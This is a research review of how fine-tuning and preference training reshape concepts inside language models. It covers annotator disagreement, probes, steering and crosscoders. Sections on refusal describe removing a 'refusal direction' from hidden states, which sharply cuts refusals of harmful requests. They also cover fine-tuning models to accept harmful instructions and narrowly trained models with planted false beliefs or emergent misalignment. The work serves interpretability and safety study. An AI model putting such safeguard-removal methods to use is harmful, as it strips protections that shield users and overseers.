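Wording matters even more for borderline cases. Purushothama and colleagues asked 14 open models and GPT-4 about each insurance case in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", adding a negation or offering lettered options. Small changes could reverse a model's answer. Some instruction-tuned models agreed moderately with people, but only at certain sizes and with certain wordings. So if a model's answer about the GPS changes after fine-tuning, researchers should check that the change holds under different wordings before they attribute it to a new concept boundary.

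### Simulated populations

The best-known study of variation between people is *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024). It examines whether a model can stand in for a population whose members have different concepts, and whether preference training makes this harder.

They simulated respondents either by raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, or by putting different text before the question. In one condition, this text described a persona's race, gender, hometown, age and occupation. The controls were unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and the same sentences with their words scrambled.

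All the models had 7 billion parameters and came in pairs:

| Without preference training | With preference training | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | Starling | AI |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | AI |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | AI |
| Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | AI |
| Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat | people |

The first task used 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". In an earlier experiment, people had chosen the color they most associated with each word, and had done so twice. The models answered the same question twice for each of 150 simulated respondents. The diversity score for a word is the average over respondents of

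|distance between the respondent's own two colors − distance between different respondents' colors| / √2,

where distance means how different two colors look to people. If one person's answers differ by 10 units and answers from different people differ by 40, the score is about 21. If both distances are the same, the score is zero, because asking another person adds no more variation than asking the same person again.

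People scored 15.82 on average, higher than any model. Preference-trained models generally scored the same as their partners or lower, except for Gemma when the researchers varied the temperature. In a regression, the estimated effect of preference training was −0.495, only about 3% of the human score.

In the second task, respondents judged similarity among ten animals or ten American politicians, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. A clustering method then estimated the probability that a population had more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The models mostly scored well below these values, and preference training lowered their probability by a further 0.079. Unlike people, the models were not generally more diverse for politicians than for animals. According to the results section, a few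 models without preference training reached human diversity on this task, although the abstract says that no model does.

Two randomly chosen simulated respondents agreed about as often as two people did, or less often. The models' answers varied, but seldom in the distinct patterns that would suggest different concepts. Unrelated and scrambled text raised diversity more than personas or temperature did, which also suggests that much of the variation was noise.

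*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a similar limit for metaphors. Every simulated pool of writers was less diverse than every human pool, and raising the temperature increased variety but reduced fluency.

### Weaknesses in the preference result

The pairs provide almost no evidence about feedback from people. Llama 2 Chat was the only model trained on human preferences, and Murthy and colleagues had to drop its partner, the Llama 2 base model, from both tasks because most of the base model's answers were invalid. The result is therefore about preferences supplied by other AI models. The Zephyr models also differ from their partners in SFT, because they share only a base model.

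The color score can also be the same whether people consistently disagree with each other or answer at random, because it takes the absolute difference for each respondent before averaging. If two colors are 40 units apart, and half the population always picks one while half always picks the other, each person's own answers differ by 0 and answers from different people differ by 20 on average. The score is then 20/√2, or 14.1. If everyone instead picks between the two colors at random every time, each person's two answers differ by either 0 or 40, the average difference between people is still 20, and the score is again 14.1.

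The formula is supposed to distinguish people who hold two different concepts from people who share one undecided concept, but it gives both groups the same score. A lower score after preference training could just mean that a model repeats itself more. The plots of average distances avoid this problem. They show that two answers from the same person are closer together than answers from different people, whereas for the models the two distances are nearly equal. The conclusion that simulated respondents are too alike is therefore better supported than the conclusion about preference training.

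### Narrower answers or narrower categories

Murthy and colleagues interpret the result as a loss of diversity in models' conceptual representations, but they measured only text answers. Preference training can make answers more uniform just by raising the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

Researchers could test whether the internal categories had narrowed too by recording hidden states for the same message under many personas, before and after preference training. They could then fit a probe to distinguish personas who would call the message harassment from those who wouldn't. If a newly fitted probe worked equally well after training, the model would still represent both views, even if it now expressed only one. If the probe failed at every layer, and the differences between personas had shrunk relative to the differences between messages, that would be good evidence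 of internal narrowing.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) examined the probabilities behind models' answers. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a tree. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, but only 31% of people name it first. Across 20 categories with human data, the top answer made up 69% of model answers and 36% of human ones. Models rarely gave even common second choices. For example, 14% of people name orange first when asked for a fruit, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. The human data came from American students around 2004, and a broader sample would probably have varied more.

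Parikh also tested open models after each stage of training. The table shows how often their answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Most of the change comes with SFT, but part of it is that the model learns to answer at all. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities that each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the top answer's share of the probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58. SFT apparently made the model more likely to give the answers it already ranked highest, without changing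 which answers those were.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) supports this. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which showed how to format a metaphor without mentioning any of the test topics. That was enough for the model to settle on a favorite metaphor for most topics, such as time as a river. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not make that the favorite, and the model still answered "river" 48% of the time. They conclude that SFT can amplify such preferences but not introduce them. However, the model learned the sandwich comparison when they repeated the example five to seven times, so SFT can introduce a new favorite with enough repetition.

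The training examples also seem to affect output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much repeated answers to the same prompt varied in meaning in versions of Olmo 3 7B. The version trained on reasoning examples from just two teacher models lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO. A version whose later SFT used more varied sources was down 38% after SFT and lost a further 23% at DPO. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% on average. Preference training therefore isn't always the main cause of lost diversity, and further training doesn't always reduce diversity much.

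Turning off the reasoning text didn't restore diversity, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights. But those weights include the ones that turn hidden states into answers, so the loss could still occur at that step. The size of the loss also varies by model family. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B gave answers about as varied as a Qwen base model's, while a tuned Qwen3 14B gave far less varied ones. Because the base model wasn't Mistral's, the comparison doesn't show how much diversity Mistral lost in its own training.

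Tuned models may still have some information about which cases are borderline. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with people, and with one another, mainly on texts that people also disagreed about. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "unknown" or "hard to say", and they were less certain on questions where three human annotators disagreed more. The word-triplet study, by contrast, found a weak link between hidden-state distances and human disagreement. A model may detect that a message is a borderline case of harassment even if it represents only one view of where the boundary should be.

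### Whose judgments the labels represent

Preference data consists of judgments by particular people, or by models used in their place, and its designers have to decide what those judgments are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own views to new cases, for example by applying a company's harassment policy. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community finds offensive. Or they can have authority to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public.

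How to treat a 60–40 split on the message about being ignored depends on which of these roles the annotators have. If they are applying company policy, the split is probably noise, and a majority label is fine. If they are providing evidence about community standards, the split is part of what the designers want to know, and a majority label discards that information. If they have authority, majority rule may be a fair way to settle the matter, but Coyne argues that it needs its own justification and that the annotators must be a random or representative sample. A handful of contractors would therefore be very unlikely to have that authority.

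The roles also affect quality control. Removing annotators who often disagree with the rest makes sense when they are applying a policy, but it would distort a survey of community standards. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none, so it can be impossible to tell whose concept of harassment a model has learned.

Combining judgments can produce a boundary that nobody holds. If half the annotators think repeated messages become harassment at the third message and half at the seventh, averaging puts the boundary at the fifth. Keeping the percentage of annotators who chose each answer, instead of only the majority label, helps, but the training objective can still exaggerate the majority's share. With β at 0.1, training against a reward model that had learned the 60–40 split exactly would move a model from even odds to about 98% for the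 majority's answer.

People also disagree about what they want from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed short descriptions of ideal AI behavior by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the descriptions. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to share unpopular views. Some respondents asked for guardrails, while others rejected them.

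Many respondents distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Someone may want a model to avoid insults in general but to write them for a character in a novel. People choosing between two answers can't express that distinction unless the prompts cover both situations.

The percentages are rough because the descriptions averaged only 40 words, and people may care about values they didn't think to mention. Classifying the descriptions also took judgment. Two people who independently classified a sample had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

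## Probes and shared features in base and chat models

Researchers can test whether a chat model represents a concept in the same way as its base model, even when people disagree about where that concept ends. One method is to pick a single concept, such as truth, and compare its direction in the two models. Another is to fit one dictionary of features to both models and look for features that only one of them uses. Results from both suggest that fine-tuning keeps many of a base model's concepts and often changes when the model uses them. The evidence is good for factual truth but much messier for concepts tied to the assistant's conduct, such as refusal.

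### Finding a direction and testing it for change

To find a direction for harassment, a researcher collects harassing and harmless messages, records the model's hidden state for each at one layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other:

*d* = average *h* (harassing) − average *h* (harmless).

Averaging cancels differences unrelated to harassment, as long as they occur equally in both sets. But if the harassing messages are also shorter, *d* will point partly toward short messages.

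The researcher repeats this with the fine-tuned model and compares the two directions. One way to compare them is by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An 8-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,000 numbers in each hidden state. Two random directions in a space of that size usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

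The other test is transfer, which means using the old direction on the new model. The researcher can use the direction as a probe to classify the new model's hidden states, or steer the model by adding the direction to those states and checking whether the answers change.

The cosine can be 1 even when the boundary has moved. In the earlier example of four messages on a line, moving every message 3 units to the right leaves *d* unchanged. Moving only A2 across the boundary shortens *d* but doesn't change its direction. The cosine is 1 in both cases, and a transferred probe detects the change only if it keeps its old threshold.

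### Factual knowledge and truth

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied these tests to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with the developer's finished assistant, called Instruct, and with a version whose only post-training was SFT on Tülu data. Meta and Mistral trained the Instruct models with their own recipes, so the SFT versions are not an earlier stage of them.

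In one study, researchers first looked for where the models store facts. They asked a model whether a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France," was true. They then repeated the question with one hidden state replaced by the matching one from "The city of Paris is in France." If the answer shifts toward "true", the replaced state carried knowledge that the model uses. Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map of where the knowledge is. The maps of the base and tuned Llama models correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

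These maps are coarse. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the many unimportant positions match almost automatically. Even so, individual positions differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is still solid for the broad pattern that the subject, the object and the last token matter most.

A base model and its tuned version can store facts in the same location but represent them differently. When the researchers moved hidden states from a base model into its tuned version, the answer almost always changed as expected, but moving them the other way often failed. The tuned models could still use the old representations, but they had also developed new ones that the base models couldn't use.

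Du and colleagues computed a truth direction by subtracting the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones. They used five sets of statements to compute it and a sixth to test it. The directions from the base, SFT and Instruct models had high cosine similarity, and the base model's direction transferred well to the other two. The table gives the percentage of statements that each probe classified correctly for Llama 3.1 8B.

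| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Base probe on Instruct | Instruct probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 98.9 | 95.2 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Average | 89.5 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

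The base probe works on the Instruct model at least as well as the Instruct model's own probe. But the hidden states did change. In the first row, the base probe correctly classifies 81% of city statements in the base model and 96% in the Instruct model, so tuning apparently separated true and false statements more cleanly along a direction that already existed.

Steering led to the same conclusion. Du and colleagues scored it by how much it changed the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible change. If this difference starts at −0.8 for false statements and steering raises it to 0.82, it has changed by 1.62 out of a possible 1.8, a score of 0.9. On the Instruct model, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, always within 0.04 of the score for the Instruct model's own direction.

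All of these statements are clearly true or clearly false. For example, a tuna is clearly not a mammal. The study therefore can't show whether tuning changes how a model treats half-truths or disputed claims.

Du and colleagues also tested whether entropy neurons could explain the sharper answer probabilities that Parikh found after SFT. These neurons, found in the last layer, make a model more or less confident without changing how it ranks the possible answers. At least eight of the ten most prominent entropy neurons in each model were the same before and after tuning, with nearly identical weights. The researchers conclude that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence. They are probably right, although neurons with the same weights can still be active to different degrees.

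### Refusal

Du and colleagues found the refusal direction by taking the average hidden state for 128 harmful requests and subtracting the average for 128 harmless ones. They added this direction, *r*, to the hidden states at one layer to induce refusal, and removed it at every layer to prevent refusal. To remove it, they replaced each hidden state *h* with *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*, where *r* has length 1. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't".

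The table shows how often each version of Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests when the researchers removed the direction, and harmless requests when they added it.

| Requests and model | Unsteered | Own direction | SFT direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, base | 21% | 17% | – | – |
| Harmful, SFT | 99% | 79% | – | 99% |
| Harmful, Instruct | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Harmless, base | 1% | 59% | – | – |
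| Harmless, SFT | 1% | 100% | – | 85% |
| Harmless, Instruct | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |

The base direction had a very low cosine similarity with both tuned directions and barely affected the Instruct model. But it made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, which Du and colleagues call an abnormal case. They suggest that SFT left the model quick to refuse and that DPO later reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. However, the two models were trained with different recipes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of DPO. Isolating it requires experiments that start from one model, such as a comparison of six preference methods and a study that tracks seven concept directions during training.

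The refusal direction from the Tülu model also worked quite well on Meta's assistant. Two organizations trained the same base model to refuse, using different data, and the resulting directions were at least partly interchangeable. So the new direction probably depends a good deal on what the base model already contained, even though the base model's refusal direction looks different.

Results for two other families were mixed. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, while removing the tuned model's own direction eliminated them. In the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the base direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction. Du and colleagues count both as failed transfers, but the Qwen result looks more like a success. Adding the base direction to the Qwen model worked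 less well. It made the model refuse 27% of harmless requests, compared with 68% for the model's own direction.

Some of the low cosine similarity may also reflect differences in prompt template and token position. The tuned models received each request in their official chat template, while the base models received it in a template that the researchers wrote. The base Llama direction came from the fourth-last token and the Instruct direction from the last one. The truth directions, by contrast, came from the same plain statements in every model. Token position can't be the whole explanation, because both Gemma directions came from the last token and still transferred poorly.

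If the contrast is real, the most likely reason is that representing truth helps a model predict text much more than representing refusal does. Pretraining text is full of passages where knowing that Paris is in France helps to predict the next word. Fine-tuning also rewards correct answers, so there is little pressure to replace a truth direction that already works. Ordinary text contains few examples of assistants declining requests, and fine-tuning has to teach the model to connect the harm in a request to a specific kind of reply at a specific point in a chat. If this reasoning is right, the concept of harassment in other people's messages should survive fine-tuning as truth does, while the category of messages the assistant should refuse to write may change more. However, the evidence for this general rule is weak because it covers only two concepts in a few models.

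### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

The name "refusal direction" may also be misleading. The Instruct model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so the difference between their averages mixes the harm in a request with the decision to refuse it. The base model refuses only a fifth of the harmful requests, so its direction probably represents mostly harm.

A change in the mixture can look like a change in the concept. Suppose two coordinates represent harm and refusal in both models, and harmless requests sit at (0, 0). Harmful requests sit at (1, 0.1) in the base model and at (1, 5) in the chat model. The cosine between the two models' directions from harmless to harmful requests is 0.29, even though harmful requests score the same on harm in both. The cosine is low because the chat model responds to harm with much stronger refusal.

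Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could lead models to represent harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the models represented the instruction as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that, even without steering, a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

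The separation is imperfect. One of the researchers' tests asked the model for an explicit answer of "No" or "Certainly". Without that request, they expect that a model steered toward refusal would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still say something like "No".

They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models' internal representation of harm barely changed, and a detector built on it did about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to flag unsafe content. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reverse a model's behavior while leaving its concept of harm mostly intact. But the evidence comes from training that undoes safety, not from the feedback that first turned a base model into an assistant. Extracting harm and refusal separately from a base model and its chat version would show how much of Du and colleagues' result is a change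 in the concept of harm.

### What DPO did to toxicity in GPT-2

The idea that preference training leaves unwanted abilities in place owes much to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model by today's standards. Each of its 24 layers has 4,096 neurons. Every neuron has an output vector, which the model multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the hidden state. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on labelled internet comments and looked for output vectors that pointed the same way as the probe. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's hidden state lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

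They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuation, and GPT-2 guided by the toxicity probe wrote the toxic one, so no person compared any answers. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic output vectors hardly changed. These vectors, like the model's other parameters, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier versions. The hidden states had shifted and now activated the toxic neurons less.

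Tiny changes to the weights of many earlier neurons produced that shift. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, but an inactive neuron in GPT-2 still has a slightly negative activation. If that activation is −0.05 and DPO moves the neuron's output vector by −0.2 along some direction, the hidden state moves by +0.01 along it. Thousands of these contributions add up to a substantial shift.

Lee and colleagues also reversed DPO's effect on toxicity by making the weights that trigger seven toxic neurons ten times larger. This raised toxicity to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. The result shows that the toxic vectors still work when triggered, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by avoiding them, because a tenfold boost to toxic neurons might make almost any model toxic.

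Dampening toxic neurons accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect, especially in newer models, although later papers sometimes reduce Lee and colleagues' finding to the claim that DPO switches off a few of these neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that claim by giving the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four original models the activations they had after DPO, and leaving everything else alone. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The distributed shift that Lee and colleagues described is still there.

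After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons pushed the hidden state less toward toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. Copying only the first group's changes into the original model reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in two models and nearly as much in the other two. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers left out every neuron that pushed more toward toxicity. More interestingly, they could imitate DPO without any training. They changed the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by 1% each, choosing the sign from the toxicity probe, and toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. A small push along an existing direction was therefore enough to get the same reduction, although the edited model's continuations overlapped less with the original Wikipedia text.

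Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, removed one component of a model at a time and measured whether the model then favored the preferred answer more or less. For the same input, some components supported the preferred answer and others opposed it. DPO substantially rearranged these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but it didn't always eliminate them.

These studies explain how a model comes to write fewer toxic words. A model could do that and still classify other people's comments as toxic or harmless exactly as before, so the results provide little evidence about where it draws the line between the two.

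### How a crosscoder compares two models

To test a direction, a researcher has to choose the concept in advance. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for concepts without being told what to look for. It assumes that each hidden state is roughly the sum of a small number of features, drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the version that compares a base model with its chat version:

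base hidden state ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ · *d*ⱼ(base) + a constant

chat hidden state ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ · *d*ⱼ(chat) + a constant.

The number *f*ⱼ measures how active feature *j* is on a piece of text, and both models share it. Each feature has two decoder vectors, *d*ⱼ(base) and *d*ⱼ(chat), which determine what the feature contributes to each model's hidden state. If only the chat model uses a feature, the feature's base vector should shrink to zero, because it doesn't help reconstruct anything in the base model. If both models use the feature, its two vectors should have similar lengths.

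The original training loss adds up three terms:

squared error for the base model + squared error for the chat model + λ Σ *f*ⱼ · (‖*d*ⱼ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ(chat)‖).

The last term is the L1 penalty on every active feature. It makes the crosscoder use only a few features at a time, so each one is more likely to mean something. Without it, the dictionary could reconstruct the hidden states from large mixtures of features that nobody could interpret.

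### Shared features that looked new

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look as if only the chat model has it, an effect they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's hidden state and 0.1 to the base model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of *u* in the base model, the loss is (0.1 − *u*)² + λ*u*. With a penalty weight λ of 0.2, the loss is smallest at *u* = 0. The same penalty reduces the chat contribution only from 1 to 0.9. The feature therefore appears to be absent from the base model, although it is present there at a tenth of the strength.

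The second problem, latent decoupling, can affect features that are equally strong in both models. One shared feature with a contribution of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate features, one for each model, also have a total penalty of λ + λ = 2λ. Because the loss is the same for both solutions, the crosscoder may split one concept into a "base-only" feature and a "chat-only" feature.

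To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature was present in the base model. They checked the part of the base hidden state that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, where a shrunken feature would end up, and the part it had reconstructed using other features, where a split feature would be. For each part, they found the multiplier β that made the feature fit best and divided it by the β for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a high ratio means the base model has it too.

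Researchers trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 features appeared to be chat-only, but most failed the test of whether they really were. The researchers found similar problems in Llama 3 models.

They solved this with an existing method called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on vector length and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts, an average of 100 per text in this case. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes weak base features to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared feature, because the split uses two of the 100 places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed the test, and they were easier to interpret.

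### What was specific to the chat model

Many of the surviving features concern the assistant's role. One is active when a user asks how to build a bomb but not when a user expresses dislike of French people, and another does the reverse. Others respond to questions about the model's own feelings, to false claims by the user, to jokes, or to requests for an answer of a certain length.

The feature for false claims seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that the truth direction exists before tuning. Both results can be true if the chat model still uses that direction to judge statements and has another feature for user mistakes that need correcting.

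About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. Minder and colleagues took the base model's hidden states, replaced only those at template tokens with the chat model's, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This brought the output at least as close to the real chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the features did. Much of what distinguishes a chat model may therefore happen where its reply begins, and an experiment on plain sentences would miss it.

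They also measured how well the features explain the difference between the models. Adding the contributions of all the features to the base model's hidden states closed 78% of the gap in output probabilities near the start of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies. The part of the hidden state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole replies. A list of chat-only features is therefore a useful sample of the changes, but it is far from complete.

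### New features or old ones in new places

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on different inputs. Suppose the base model has a direction for apologizing that is active on letters of complaint but not on requests for bomb instructions. If the chat model activates the same direction on those requests, the crosscoder may learn a chat-only feature for them, because the base model's activations there have no apology component to reconstruct.

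In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning works mainly through this kind of reuse. They fitted dictionaries of 65,536 features to six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then used them to reconstruct the hidden states of the chat versions. Reconstruction got only 7% to 8% worse, mostly because of the switch to chat text rather than the switch of models. It hardly got worse in the Qwen models, perhaps because their pretraining data already included many conversations. That could also help explain why the base refusal direction transferred better in Du and colleagues' Qwen model.

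To approximate the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B, researchers combined the 64 base-model features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model. They did the same with the 64 features that responded most in the base model. Only five features appeared in both lists.

| Features chosen by their response in | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
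|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

A combination of features from the base model's dictionary can control refusal in the chat model, provided they are the features the chat model activates on harmful requests. This is good evidence that the chat model reuses features from the base model. But Galichin and colleagues go too far when they say that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones. A cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The dictionary also has many more features than the hidden state has dimensions, so a large enough combination could approximate almost any direction, including a new one.

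### Narrow fine-tuning

Training on a single narrow topic may change so little that an ordinary crosscoder doesn't detect it. The crosscoder has a limited number of active features per text, and it reduces its error most by using them for common features that both models share. It therefore leaves out features that appear rarely and contribute little, even if they change the model's behavior a lot.

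Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss to correct this. Let Δ be the fine-tuned hidden state minus the original one. The new term is

‖Δ − Σ *f*ⱼ · (*d*ⱼ(tuned) − *d*ⱼ(original))‖²,

where the sum includes only features that the researchers have set aside for differences. Shared features can't reduce this part of the loss, so the crosscoder has to use the others to explain what changed. The researchers also had both models answer the same kinds of general prompts and trained the crosscoder on the answers, which makes small differences in behavior easier to pick up.

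The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that others had deliberately trained to have odd traits. One gave 450°F as the oven temperature bakers recommend for cakes, and another showed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Several gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about one, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models, while none of the older crosscoders did so in more than six. The evidence for the cat model was weak, because steering the original model with the feature also produced expressions of affection for dogs and elephants.

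Kassem and colleagues found no differences when they applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is a rather easy check, because identical models have identical hidden states. Comparing two models that differ only through harmless extra training would be a harder and more useful test.

The features they found could also steer the models from before the narrow training. The paper calls these base models, though some had already been instruction-tuned. Adding the cake feature made the original model agree with the false claim about oven temperature, and adding the misalignment feature made it give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues describe the misalignment direction as an ability that was present but normally inactive. That explanation is plausible for harmful answers, which are common in pretraining text, but less convincing for the cake belief, which researchers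 invented. Steering with the cake feature may only have pushed the model toward talking about hot ovens and agreeing.

None of these ten models learned its trait from preference feedback. They show that even a small internal change can matter, but RLHF or DPO on a wide range of conversations may produce a different pattern of changes.

### Readable information and used information

An accurate probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests. A probe for harm would give almost the same reading before and after that training, even though the models' behavior had reversed.

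Steering gives stronger evidence than probing, because researchers change the hidden state and check how the answer changes. But steering can produce hidden states that ordinary text never does, and researchers often pick the layer and token where it works best. A direction can therefore change the answer when added even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it. In Du and colleagues' SFT model, removing the refusal direction left 79% of the refusals in place.

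Almost all of these experiments also compare clear cases, such as requests for explosives and everyday requests, so they can't show whether tuning changed how a model classifies an ambiguous message like "Everyone can see you're ignoring me". Testing that would require applying the original probe and threshold to many messages that people disagree about.

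## Experiments that compare training methods

To isolate the effect of a training method, researchers start from a single model and try to change only the method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of learning from preferences. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with RLVR as ways of teaching chat models mathematics or programming. The method clearly affected the hidden states in both studies, but neither study held everything else constant.

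### Six ways to learn from preferences

Sinha and colleagues trained SmolLM3 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B with each of six methods. They call the starting models "base", but all three had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows what further preference training does to a chat model. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI judged the answers.

| Method | What the model learns from | Tie to the starting model | Learning rate, relative to DPO |
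|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | its own answers, scored by a reward model | KL penalty | 6× |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | several of its own answers to a prompt, each scored against the group's average | none in this study | 2× |
| DPO | pairs of preferred and rejected answers | built into the loss | 1× |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | the same kind of pairs, using the average probability per token | none | 1× |
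| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | pairs, while also imitating the preferred answer | none | 10× |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | single answers labelled good or bad | built into the loss | 1× |

PPO and GRPO have the model write new answers during training, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls online learning. The other four methods learn from a fixed set of answers. ORPO needs no separate SFT stage because its loss combines ordinary imitation with a preference term (*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, 2026).

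The researchers froze the original weights and trained only small adapters. They added one to each attention matrix, in the form of a product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 16. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, that means training 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million. Training all the weights could produce larger or different changes.

To measure the effect, the researchers recorded the hidden state *h*₊ after each preferred answer and *h*₋ after the rejected one, and fitted a probe *w* so that *w* · (*h*₊ − *h*₋) would be positive. They used 10,000 pairs at every layer and reported the best layer. The appendix mentions the final token of the prompt, but the model processes text from left to right, so both hidden states would be identical there, and the researchers must have used the end of the answer. The table shows how often the probe scored the preferred answer higher in pairs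 it hadn't been fitted on.

| | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.766 | 0.844 | 0.890 |
| KTO | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| GRPO | 0.818 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| PPO | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.890 |
| SimPO | 0.766 | 0.846 | 0.891 |
| DPO | 0.767 | 0.803 | 0.847 |
| ORPO | 0.769 | 0.786 | 0.854 |

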